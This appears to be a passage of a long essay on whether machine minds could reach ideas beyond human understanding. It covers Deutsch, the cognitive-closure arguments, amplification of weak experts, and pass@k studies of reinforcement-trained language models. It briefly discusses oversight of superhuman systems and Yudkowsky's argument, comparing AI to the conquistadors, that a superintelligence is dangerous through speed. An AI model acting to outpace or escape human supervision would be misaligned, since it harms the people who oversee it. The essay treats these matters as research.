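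A defender of Deutsch replied that Deutsch never equated computing with understanding, and treats universal computation and universal explanation as separate things. That seems to be a correct reading. But the pencil-and-paper argument is so persuasive because we have a mathematical theory of universal computation. If universal explanation is something else, it needs its own support, and so far it has only the guess about a single jump.

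Deutsch's proposal to upgrade our own hardware raises the question of who would be doing the understanding. The commenter who wrote about the pencil accepts that if engineers added better hardware to a brain slowly enough, its owner might come to understand anything. But the later self might not be able to explain it to the earlier one, just as an adult cannot explain to a child in kindergarten what group theory implies for semiconductors. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols but would not know what they were for. This example supports Deutsch as much as his critic, because the child did grow up to understand the subject through ordinary schooling. An adult who needed new hardware to follow an idea would be in a different position, and whether we would say that a human being had understood it depends on how much of the mind was still human.

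### Whether everybody is universal

Patel asked Deutsch whether a "village idiot" could create the theory of quantum computing if he wanted to. In one national survey, more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel suggested that if these people cannot explain quantum computing, then people in general are not universal explainers.

Deutsch answered that brain damage can leave someone below the threshold, but that a fifth of the population is far too many for brain damage to explain. He thinks the difference lies in software, by which he means ideas, habits and culture. A friend of his would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, although nothing about his brain prevents him. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never meant to speak. He says people who cannot read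 a driving licence are in effect living in another culture and would have to learn much more than a language to join ours.

Patel then cited studies of identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that researchers cannot control for everything. For example, he said, IQ might depend on how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and adults might treat twins alike because of something in their appearance that nobody has identified.

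That is possible, but an unknown cause could explain away almost any evidence. Deutsch would do better to claim only that some people, rather than all, are universal. But this would weaken his case, because if some healthy people would never arrive at quantum theory, even with endless time and a good library, then minds differ in something besides speed and memory. A machine might exceed the best physicists in that respect.

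### What a millionfold speed-up adds

In the example of the idea that takes ten right choices, speed made up for blind guessing only on short problems. If the choices are yes-or-no, and the thinker again finds out only at the end whether all of them were right, each further choice doubles the work. A thinker who becomes a million times faster can therefore handle only about 20 more choices in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million.

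A person who checks one combination a second without stopping needs about a year to check every combination of 25 yes-or-no choices. At a million times that speed, the person could cover 45 choices in the same time. A million people working at the higher speed and dividing up the combinations could cover 65. If an idea took 100 choices, they would need 40 billion years to check every combination.

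Making better choices helps far more. A thinker who makes each choice correctly with probability *p* needs on average (1/*p*)^*n* attempts to get all *n* choices right in a single attempt. The table shows the number of choices for which this takes an average of one year.

| Chance that each choice is right | One attempt a second | A million attempts a second |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (blind guessing) | 25 choices | 45 choices |
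| 90% | 164 choices | 295 choices |
| 99% | about 1,700 choices | about 3,100 choices |

A thinker who goes from choosing correctly 90% of the time to 99% gets about ten times as deep, while a millionfold speed-up less than doubles the depth. But speed helps more when a thinker already chooses well. The same speed-up takes the guesser 20 choices deeper and the thinker who is right 99% of the time nearly 1,400 choices deeper.

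Deutsch would probably reply that no scientist works through combinations like this. People build explanations in layers, and each layer lets them ignore most of what lies beneath it. His book *The Beginning of Infinity* borrows an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which a network of dominoes works as a computer and tests whether 641 is prime. One domino will fall only if the network finds a divisor, and it stays standing. Saying that 641 is prime explains this much better than following every other domino would. Ruthenis describes the same ability as turning many things into one. A long sequence of chess moves becomes a strategy, and a crowd of traders becomes a market with its own rules, which we can learn without tracking each trader.

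A thinker has far fewer combinations to try if it can build an idea in layers and test each layer before starting the next. An idea that takes 60 yes-or-no choices has 2^60 combinations, and trying them all at one a second would take 37 billion years. If the choices fall into six such layers of ten, there are at most 6 × 2^10 = 6,144 combinations to try, which takes less than two hours. The number of layers a thinker can build in a given period also grows in proportion to its speed, so a thinker who is a million times faster can build a million times as many.

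This is a strong reply, and it explains how people with small working memories got as far as quantum theory. But somebody has to find the layers, and they must be ones that a thinker can test separately. Even a layer that has passed its tests for years can be wrong for the next problem, as chains of carbon atoms were for benzene. A mind that was better at finding the right layers would have an advantage over us other than speed or memory. Deutsch can argue that people might eventually find the same layers, but nothing in the calculation suggests that they would do so in any realistic time.

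### Ideas that come when a field is ready

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed the calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Cases like these suggest that once a field has what a discovery requires, somebody will make the discovery, and that the particular person doesn't matter very much.

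Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in the early 1960s. He argued that multiple discovery is the normal case, and that many discoveries are credited to one scientist only because another stopped working on the problem after hearing the news. With Elinor Barber he examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and two had nine. He also argued that a genius makes alone the discoveries that a number of other scientists would have made later without him. Lord Kelvin, for example, had a part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, which 30 other scientists also made between them.

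Coincidences of this sort are weaker evidence than they seem. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded pickers who each reach for one at random. On average, 368 apples get one picker, 184 get two, 80 get three or more and 368 get none, even though no apple is riper than any other. If 10,000 people reach instead, there is about a 95% chance that every apple gets at least one picker. Adding people works this well only because Price put every apple within reach. Merton's cases likewise include only discoveries that people made, so they can't show whether there are ideas that nobody could have had.

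Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, relies on numbers as well as ability in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He describes "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. A million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million years of expert work in a year, though Amodei expects limits other than intelligence to slow them down. A country of scientists as able as Kelvin would be extraordinary even without a new kind of thought. But Amodei's example starts with geniuses, so it leaves open whether enough ordinary thinkers could do the same.

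### Splitting hard thinking into small steps

Six years earlier, Amodei had helped to write a proposal that depends on the answer. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, were looking for a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for any person to judge, such as setting economic policy. Their method has four steps:

1. A person takes a hard question and thinks of easier subquestions that would help to answer it.
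2. Copies of the AI system answer the subquestions, and the person combines their answers.
3. The system learns to predict the combined answer directly.
4. The person starts again, with copies of the improved system as assistants.

If all goes well, the system approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and it worked almost as well as training on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split the problems in these tasks, so the experiments didn't test whether people can split real problems. The researchers also concede that solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient than considering a problem as a whole.

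*Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, describes a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate parts of it to 100 fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on. After three rounds of delegation, 1,010,101 people have worked a total of about 250,000 hours, or 126 working years for one person, although nobody has thought about anything for more than 15 minutes. It is unclear whether they could learn as much physics as one person who studied it for 126 years.

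In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that human minds could reach the same insights given enough time and numbers. He calls a group of minds organized for this purpose a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", because none of its members needs to know what the whole is doing. He imagines workers who live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and are bright enough to learn algebra by the evening. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses information about how quickly a slope is changing. He chose this example because he knows of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough to someone without calculus. The workers might succeed by following the steps of an intelligent program, but he says each would then be like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer.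 He also isn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

In his replies in the same document, Christiano agrees that a system of this kind can do no better than a person who thinks for an arbitrarily long time. But he expects that people would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each had only a short time. He thinks the dispute is about how far thinking can be split up, and hopes that experiments will settle it. Yudkowsky concedes that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things, so he objects mainly to short lives and low ability, not to relying on many people.

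### What happened when people tried it

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an early experiment that Ought's collaborators had under way in the autumn of 2018. In it, 103 programmers took ten-minute turns working on mathematical programming problems. Each programmer was new to the problem and worked from the previous one's notes and code. They started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four.

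A player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for a problem of this type. The relay spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, which is within that range, and still failed nine times out of ten. The comparison is rough because some problems had many turns and others very few. Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison, and they point out that practised players might have done better.

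One chain of 41 players got most of the way through a problem but never found a one-line bug, because a ten-minute turn was too short to understand the program and look for the fault. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document, but made good progress when an earlier player had left a task that needed no knowledge of the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. This agrees with the argument about layers, since the work could pass from one person to another wherever somebody had already found a good place to divide it.

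Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument one step at a time. An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, with supporting quotations. Another expert chose quotations against the claim. In the longer version of the argument, smaller claims connected the quotations to the main claim. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The main claim counted as true only if every step passed.

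For 49 claims, the judges' combined verdicts were right 55% of the time when they saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when they also saw the smaller claims connecting the two. Accuracy rose as the judges saw more, as Christiano would hope. But Ought chose the pass marks afterwards to suit each version, and two other choices lowered the longest version's accuracy to 59% and 55%. Ought calls the method brittle and says the results do not show whether the two longer versions really differ.

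Some of the mistakes came from evidence that would not fit into a step. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The review called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", and a judge who saw only those words might well picture teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review would gather that they were immature adults, but the signs were too scattered to fit in a short quotation.

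Errors also accumulate over long chains of steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and the answer depends on 1,000 of them, the chance that all are right is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. EleutherAI, a research group, saw this on a small scale when it had the language model GPT-3 solve arithmetic problems by splitting them into parts. The number of mistakes rose with the depth of the splitting. Newer models are far more reliable, but even small error rates compound over many steps.

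If three people do each step independently and the majority decides, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the chance of getting through all 1,000 steps rises to 74%. But this works only if people make different mistakes. In one analysis of Ought's results, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. Adding more judges with the same blind spot would not have corrected those errors, but a single judge who noticed the missing evidence could have.

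The experiments are stronger evidence against very short contributions than against large numbers of thinkers. Any of the better relay players could have solved the problems alone in an hour or so, so they lacked context. A million copies of an AI system would not have to work in ten-minute turns, and they could all start with the same memories. But this doesn't show whether ordinary thinkers, even long-lived ones, could replace an exceptional one. Merton's figures for Kelvin suggest that they might, but Kelvin's 30 substitutes included Helmholtz and Stokes, who were not ordinary thinkers.

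### If speed and numbers are all there is

Even if no new kind of thought exists, more of the existing kind could transform the world. Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, made this point about the fiction of Greg Egan, in which all minds face the same basic limits of computing. If Egan is right, AI systems could still think millions of times faster than people, copy themselves and coordinate better than any human group. They could also raise their weaker abilities to the best level found in any person or animal. The people who made the Industrial Revolution had the same brains as their ancestors, yet they greatly increased the rate of economic growth.

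Universality would also do little to help people keep up. If a million systems each wrote one perfectly clear page of new results a day, a person who read a hundred pages a day would need 27 years to read the first day's output.

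## The view that some insights lie beyond human minds

Deutsch's conclusion depends on his guess that a mind has only one jump to make. The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, argues that biology gives us reason to expect limits instead. Since the 1970s he has divided unanswered questions into *problems*, which human minds are in principle able to solve, and *mysteries*, which they are not. His argument for mysteries is roughly this:

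1. Human beings are organisms, and their genes enable them to develop in certain ways.
2. Whatever enables an organism to develop in one way also prevents it from developing in others. The genes that give us arms and a mammal's eyes keep us from growing wings and an insect's eyes.
3. The mind is part of the organism, so the same holds for our ability to think.
4. Some questions are therefore mysteries for us, although a mind with a different structure might find them easy.

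Rats never learn to run a maze in which the right turns follow the prime numbers, however much training they get, because they lack the concept of a prime number. Chomsky suspects that some other intelligence might watch us struggle in the same way.

Chomsky calls his conclusion a truism, but only the first three steps come close to being one. A Turing-complete computer also has a fixed structure, but it can in principle carry out any computation. We cannot grow wings, but we can fly, and Chomsky himself mentions that people can sometimes match the navigation of ants and bees by using instruments. Deutsch thinks that our explanations can improve forever, and Chomsky replies that infinite is not the same as limitless. English has infinitely many sentences, and none of them is Greek. This shows that an endless supply of explanations could still leave some out, but it doesn't show that ours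 does, since English speakers can learn Greek.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, calls a mind *epistemically bounded* if there are important limits on the beliefs it can entertain. He thought any evolved mind would be bounded, mainly because its concepts are limited. A mind can consider a hypothesis only if it has the concepts to express it. In Fodor's view, experience can combine our basic concepts but cannot add to them, so we are born with all the basic concepts we will ever have. Evolution does not guarantee that these include every concept a true theory might need, and a theory that needs a missing concept is out of our reach in principle.

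Few people accept the premise about inborn concepts, which seems to imply that Aristotle was born with the makings of the concept of an electron. But Fodor also makes a point that does not depend on it. Although logicians have shown that even the most complicated computation can be built from a few basic operations, a creature might not be able to build it by learning from the experience it actually gets. The same objection applies to Deutsch's claim that a brain can run any program, because a brain that could run a program might have no way of acquiring it.

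*Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds that a mind could be limited in how it can combine its concepts, in which hypotheses it can arrive at, and in the resources it has for processing them. Paper and computers would help with the last limit, but it is less clear that they would help with the others.

### A problem that McGinn thinks we cannot solve

Neither of these arguments requires anyone to name a mystery. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), did name one, which is how the brain produces consciousness. He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property or a theory if none of its ways of forming concepts could lead to a grasp of it. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, though electrons are no less real for that. He then argues as follows:

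1. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, since otherwise consciousness would be a miracle.
2. We could form a concept of this property only by examining our own experience, by observing the brain or by inferring it from what we observe.
3. Examining our experience acquaints us with pains and colours, but not with the way they depend on the brain.
4. Observing the brain shows us things arranged in space, and no spatial property would make the link intelligible.
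5. Inference does not help, because we introduce new concepts only to explain what we observe, and purely physical concepts are enough to explain physical observations.
6. We are therefore cognitively closed to the property.

McGinn supports this with the example of bats, which find their way by echoes. A complete theory of consciousness would explain what a bat experiences. To understand the theory, we would need a concept of that experience, and he thinks only a creature that has such experiences can form one.

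Step 5 is the weakest. Physicists introduced fields and curved space-time to explain their observations, and hardly anyone beforehand would have listed these among the concepts that inference could supply. Step 4 relies on what seems intelligible to us now. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's later book, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) counted seven uses of "seem" in two crucial pages.

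Even if the argument works, it gives little support to anyone who expects a stronger machine to have insights that we lack. McGinn says in a footnote that a large increase in general intelligence would not remove this limit. Our descendants would still fail, however large their frontal lobes, if they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. To succeed, a mind would have to form concepts in some other way, perhaps by thinking about the brain and consciousness as we think about numbers. McGinn calls a problem *relatively* closed if some possible minds could solve it, as people can do arithmetic that armadillos cannot, and *absolutely* closed if none could. He would not be surprised if this one were absolutely closed. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, published in the London Review of Books, Fodor sums up the position by saying that either we are not smart enough or "we're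 smart in the wrong way", and adds that these may be the same thing. McGinn treats them as different, since he thinks only a different way of forming concepts could help.

### Questions we understand and answers we don't

Dennett accepts that some phenomena might defy human understanding forever, but the comparison with a monkey does not convince him. A monkey cannot understand either a question about electrons or its answer, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". Humans do understand the questions about consciousness, so he asks for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question and definitely could not understand the answer. He also points out that Chomsky and Fodor say the human brain can understand an unlimited number of sentences, and asks why these should not include the ones that state the solution.

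The remark about sentences is too quick, because anyone who reads English can parse "every compact Hausdorff space is normal", but without some topology they will not know what it means. The demand for an example is harder to meet. McGinn mentions children, who can often see a problem long before they can follow its solution, but they become able to follow it as they grow up. He also imagines a mind whose concepts are all copies of things it has perceived. It could never form the concept of an atom, so the physical world might puzzle it permanently. This example is coherent, but Dennett wanted a real creature.

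Dennett's reply covers only the questions we can ask. If creatures that lack an answer usually lack the question too, as monkeys do, then ideas beyond us would not show up as puzzles, and the fact that no scientific question looks hopeless would be very weak evidence that no such ideas exist. A machine could still use such an idea to answer a question we had asked, just as electrons explain the lightning that monkeys see.

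Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two ways people can fail to understand something. They may be unable to produce the true theory of it, or they may have the theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively. McGinn wants to establish the first, but his evidence is that the problem bewilders us, which bears only on the second. For example, physicists find it impossible to picture a particle in two places at once, as quantum mechanics allows, yet they use Schrödinger's equation to predict what particles will do.

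Psychological closure, as these two philosophers use the term, is a milder limit than being beyond human understanding. A physicist who cannot picture a particle in two places at once can still spot a mistake in a colleague's calculation and think of a new experiment. Most of us would say this physicist understands quantum mechanics fairly well.

Chomsky draws a gloomier lesson from Isaac Newton. Seventeenth-century scientists thought they understood something when they could describe it as a machine whose parts push on one another. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, which Newton himself considered "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. According to Chomsky, scientists never overcame this difficulty and settled for making their theories of the world intelligible instead of the world itself. Vlerick and Boudry are more hopeful about intuition, and quote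 a reminder that people once found it just as hard to accept that the Earth moves and that microbes can kill. On either reading, Newton produced a theory that failed his own test of intelligibility, so people can reach an idea even when it offends every intuition they have.

### The comparison with apes

People who expect superhuman machines more often base their argument on a comparison with apes than on consciousness. If apes differed from us only in how fast they think, they would do physics slowly, but they do none. So minds can differ in what they can think as well as in speed. We have no obvious reason to believe that human minds are the most capable possible, and a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond an ape's might have thoughts that we lack entirely.

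In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds an argument from differences among people. Someone with congenital amusia cannot recognise or hum a simple tune but may be normal in almost every other respect. He infers that such abilities need special circuits in the brain as well as general intelligence. If so, there may be abilities that no human has but that a machine might have, even with no more computing power than a brain. This is a good reason to expect that such a machine would think differently, but it is weaker evidence that it would reach insights humans could not. A person with amusia can still read a score, measure the pitches with an instrument and learn why the tune resolves where it does.

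Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that we misjudge the scale of intelligence because we imagine it running from the village idiot to Einstein. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, he thinks those two people would be almost at the same point. Bostrom describes the scale in a similar way. Einstein's brain and the village idiot's have the same design and are nearly the same size, whereas a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If a tiny difference let Einstein discover relativity when most of us could not, a somewhat larger one might let a mind reach ideas that no human has ever had.

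The size of the gap between the average person and Einstein depends on what one measures. It is small in brain anatomy but large in contributions to physics, where the average person and the chimpanzee both score about zero. The example also counts against part of the conclusion, because many thousands of students learn relativity every year although almost none of them could have discovered it. No amount of teaching would make a chimpanzee understand it. Placing a machine further along the line than humans does not show whether we could learn its ideas, as students learn relativity, or would be as unable to understand them as chimpanzees are to understand relativity.

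Yudkowsky's case for danger does not require the second possibility. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book he wrote with Nate Soares, relies mainly on speed. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if matching one neural signal took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. The supplement mentions better thinking as a further gain. Its historical example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered.

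A defender of universality can accept everything about apes and deny that it applies to us. There may be only one threshold, marked by language and later by writing, with apes below it and humans above it. Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli give this idea some support in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), a review of experiments on animal minds. They argue that many animals notice when two things look alike, but only humans reason about relations between relations, as when we see that a key is to a lock as a password is to an account. They regard this as a real break between human and animal minds, though many of the researchers who commented on the paper disagreed. Penn and his colleagues also doubt that language alone explains the break, partly because people who have lost most of their language through brain damage can still reason about causes.

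If they are right, one brain can be closed to ideas that a fairly similar brain finds easy, as Chomsky and McGinn's view requires. A creature able to think about relations of any order may have nothing further to gain, but nobody has shown this. An ape could not have worked out which ability it was missing by comparing itself with a monkey.

The comparison also attributes to brains some of what is due to history. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and, like apes, did no physics for nearly all of that time. Someone who grew up alone today would do none either. But apes do not catch up when they share our surroundings. The psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home from 1947, and after years of training she could say about four words. Other apes did much better with signs, but none learned to do science.

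### Whether intelligence is a ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he writes that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, because intelligence consists of many abilities and each species has its own mixture. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns. Kelly thinks that the human mind is just as specialised and that every mind involves trade-offs, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

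This is a strong objection to placing Einstein and a mouse on one line. It is weaker against the argument from apes, which requires only one important ability that one creature has and another lacks. The point about trade-offs is also weaker than it looks. Squirrels may be better than people at finding acorns, but they don't do science. A machine could likewise be worse than people at some things and still be better at everything that physics requires.

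Kelly's view is closer to his opponents' than it first appears. He predicts that engineers will invent ways of thinking that do not exist in nature, just as they achieved flight with propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping. His list of possible minds includes one that runs on a quantum computer and whose logic we could not understand. He would call these minds alien rather than superhuman, but such a mind would think by a different process from ours, and some of its ideas might be beyond human understanding.

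### How many parts a mind can hold at once

The comparison with apes does not explain why a human would be unable to think a particular thought. One possible explanation is the limit on *working memory*, which holds information while we think with it. The central part of working memory holds only three to five meaningful items in young adults, according to *The Magical Mystery Four*, a review of the research. Learning an abstraction that relates many parts may require considering them all together. A machine that could hold 400 parts at once might therefore learn abstractions that no person could.

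Counting items is a crude measure of a mind's capacity, because some items are much harder to relate than others. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (1998), Halford, Wilson and Phillips proposed measuring it by the number of variables a mind can relate at one time. Halford and other colleagues later tested this capacity in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), using statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the others.

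For example, suppose fertiliser makes plants grow 10 cm taller in the sun but only 4 cm taller in the shade. The difference of 6 cm is a two-way interaction between fertiliser and light. If that difference is 6 cm in wet soil but 1 cm in dry soil, there is also a three-way interaction of 5 cm. Each further variable adds another layer of differences between differences. If every variable has two values, a bar graph needs four bars for a two-way interaction, 16 for a four-way interaction and 32 for a five-way one.

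The participants, 30 academics, saw bar graphs with incomplete descriptions and had to complete each description to fit its graph. Halford's team chose this task because it is hard to break into smaller ones. Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way ones. One participant said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back," according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). Halford concluded that people cannot conceive of more than four dimensions or understand a world with five.

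The experiment is fairly good evidence that people cannot relate five variables in their heads, but it involved few people and one type of task. The remark about a five-dimensional world claims much more than the experiment shows, since mathematicians routinely prove theorems about spaces with any number of dimensions. The experiment also comes close to meeting Dennett's demand, because the participants understood the question but could not find the answer.

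But they could have worked out the five-way interaction with a pencil, by subtracting the 32 bars in pairs to get 16 differences, subtracting those in pairs, and continuing until one number was left. This takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. Dennett, like Deutsch, relies on pencil, paper and computers, and says that our brains could not grasp even long division without such help.

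A pencil helps with far more than this example. Any rule that turns a list of yes-or-no facts into a yes-or-no answer can be broken into steps that combine two facts at a time, which is how computer chips work. So in principle, a person with a small working memory could work through any such rule. But the mathematician Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that for almost all rules, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of facts. A typical rule with 100 facts takes around 10^28 steps, and no machine could learn it either. The working-memory argument is about rules that are short enough for a machine to learn but have too many interacting parts for a person to take in.

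Deutsch would answer that people build such ideas in layers. But as Halford and colleagues recognise, treating several things as one, which psychologists call *chunking*, hides how those things are related. While physicists treat speed as a single quantity, for example, they cannot see how it depends on distance and time. This does no harm if the parts affect the rest of the problem only through the chunk. But if each part also interacts separately with everything else, any chunk leaves out something important, and the problem lacks the layers that human thinkers usually rely on.

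It is hard to say whether nature contains many rules of this second kind. The known laws of physics are mostly simple. This may be because most of nature's rules are simple, or because people found the simple ones first, since those were the ones they could find. In a living cell, thousands of genes affect one another, and biologists have found few laws as simple as Newton's.

The working-memory argument supports the claim that some ideas are out of reach in practice, and makes a reasonable case that some are beyond human understanding. Someone who has done the 31 subtractions knows the size of the interaction, but may have no sense of what it means for the plants. Halford also warned that people with too many variables to consider may simplify the task and make the wrong decision. A person might also simplify a machine's explanation and believe they had followed it.

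### Testing claims about thoughts nobody can have

The claim that some ideas lie beyond human minds is hard to test. However many discoveries people make, there could always be another that they cannot make. Popper thought no observation could refute this sort of statement, and people cannot give an example from their own thinking to support it.

Logicians can prove a related claim, that some statements can be proved from a given set of axioms only by proofs too long for any person or machine to write down. Consider the statement "This statement has no proof from these axioms shorter than 10^100 symbols", where the axioms are a standard set for arithmetic. If it had such a proof, it would be false, and the axioms would lead to a contradiction. So if the axioms are consistent, the statement is true. It also has a proof from the axioms, because one could in principle check every shorter candidate,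 but that proof is too long to write down. Yet we needed only a few sentences to show that the statement is true, because we also assumed that the axioms are consistent. Adding an assumption can therefore bring a conclusion within reach of a mind that could not otherwise prove it, and people can adopt a new assumption once somebody suggests it.

Machines allow a more direct test, because we can point to an idea in a machine without having it ourselves. Suppose a machine predicts something far better than any expert and tries to teach people how. If they then do as well as the machine on new cases without its help, the idea was not beyond them. If they fail, the idea may be beyond them, or the explanation may have been poor. The test can therefore disprove a claim that a particular idea is beyond human understanding, but no single failure can prove it.

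Chomsky thinks experiments could help locate the boundary between problems and mysteries. The pattern of failures might be more informative than their number. If working memory limits what people can understand, their understanding should get worse as more parts interact, even when the explanation is just as short and the teacher just as skilled. People with larger working memories should also be able to handle more interacting parts before they fail. If poor teaching were the only obstacle, we would have no particular reason to expect either result. Claims that an idea is out of reach in principle are harder to test this way, because learning an idea from a machine doesn't show that people could have produced it.

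## Does training give language models new abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Language models allow a cleaner comparison than people do. Researchers can keep a copy of a model from before a round of training, give both versions the same problems, and let the old one try each problem thousands of times. Training has only made the model more efficient if the old version eventually solves everything the new one does, but has given it new abilities if some of those problems stay unsolved however often the old version tries. This is a measurable form of the dispute about stronger minds, although the weaker mind is an earlier version of the model rather than a person.

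Most of the experiments concern *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the method behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. It usually starts from a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks the final answers. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that passed and less likely to write ones like those that failed.

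### Counting tries with pass@k

*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts solves a problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a base model solves a certain problem in 0.1% of its attempts, and training raises this to 20%.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
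|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 10 | 1% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 5,000 | 99% | nearly 100% |

Someone who allows one attempt sees a 200-fold improvement, and someone who allows 5,000 sees almost none.

Researchers don't know *p*, so they run *n* attempts, count the *c* right ones, and estimate pass@*k* as the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one right answer. If two of ten attempts are right, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no right answer. The other 64 contain at least one, so the estimate of pass@3 is 64/120, or 53%.

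OpenAI researchers used this estimate in 2021 to score programs that language models had written. In 2024, the developers of the model DeepSeekMath noticed that reinforcement learning could raise pass@1 without raising pass@k for larger *k*.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2025) then tested this systematically in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and made up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did much better with one attempt, but the base models generally caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. The figures below are for one 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems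 that it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a set of 51 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those 20.

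Yue and colleagues concluded that current training leaves a model's reasoning within the bounds of its base model. They suspect that without what the model has already learned, hardly any attempt would succeed and training would have nothing to reward. They also suspect that this prior learning confines the model, because attempts that depart from it are mostly nonsense and go unrewarded, so training makes them even rarer. By contrast, *distillation*, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, raised the whole pass@k curve.

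*What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, a loss equal to only one problem in a set of 30. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a related pattern in factual recall. Trained models were well ahead of untrained models at up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed as attempts approached 256, which suggests that the untrained models already held many of the facts but rarely produced them.

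### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. A base model that catches up at large *k* may therefore just be guessing.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. The base model had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 hard school-level problems and on five of six hard AIME problems. But it is difficult to judge whether reasoning is valid, as one of the two solutions they print as correct shows. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain things. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then writes 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel, giving the right answer, 73. The method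 is sound, but a strict marker would not accept the working.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude lucky answers in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* by counting an attempt only if another language model also approved the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every *k* up to 1,024. It showed no gain on Minerva, which includes many physics problems, and little on easier sets. The judge had only 8 billion parameters and made mistakes, although Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and reviewed some of the hardest cases by hand.

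The objection weakens the case from mathematics but not the one from programming. A program has to pass a whole set of tests, which is nearly impossible to do by guessing, and the base models caught up in programming too.

### Longer training

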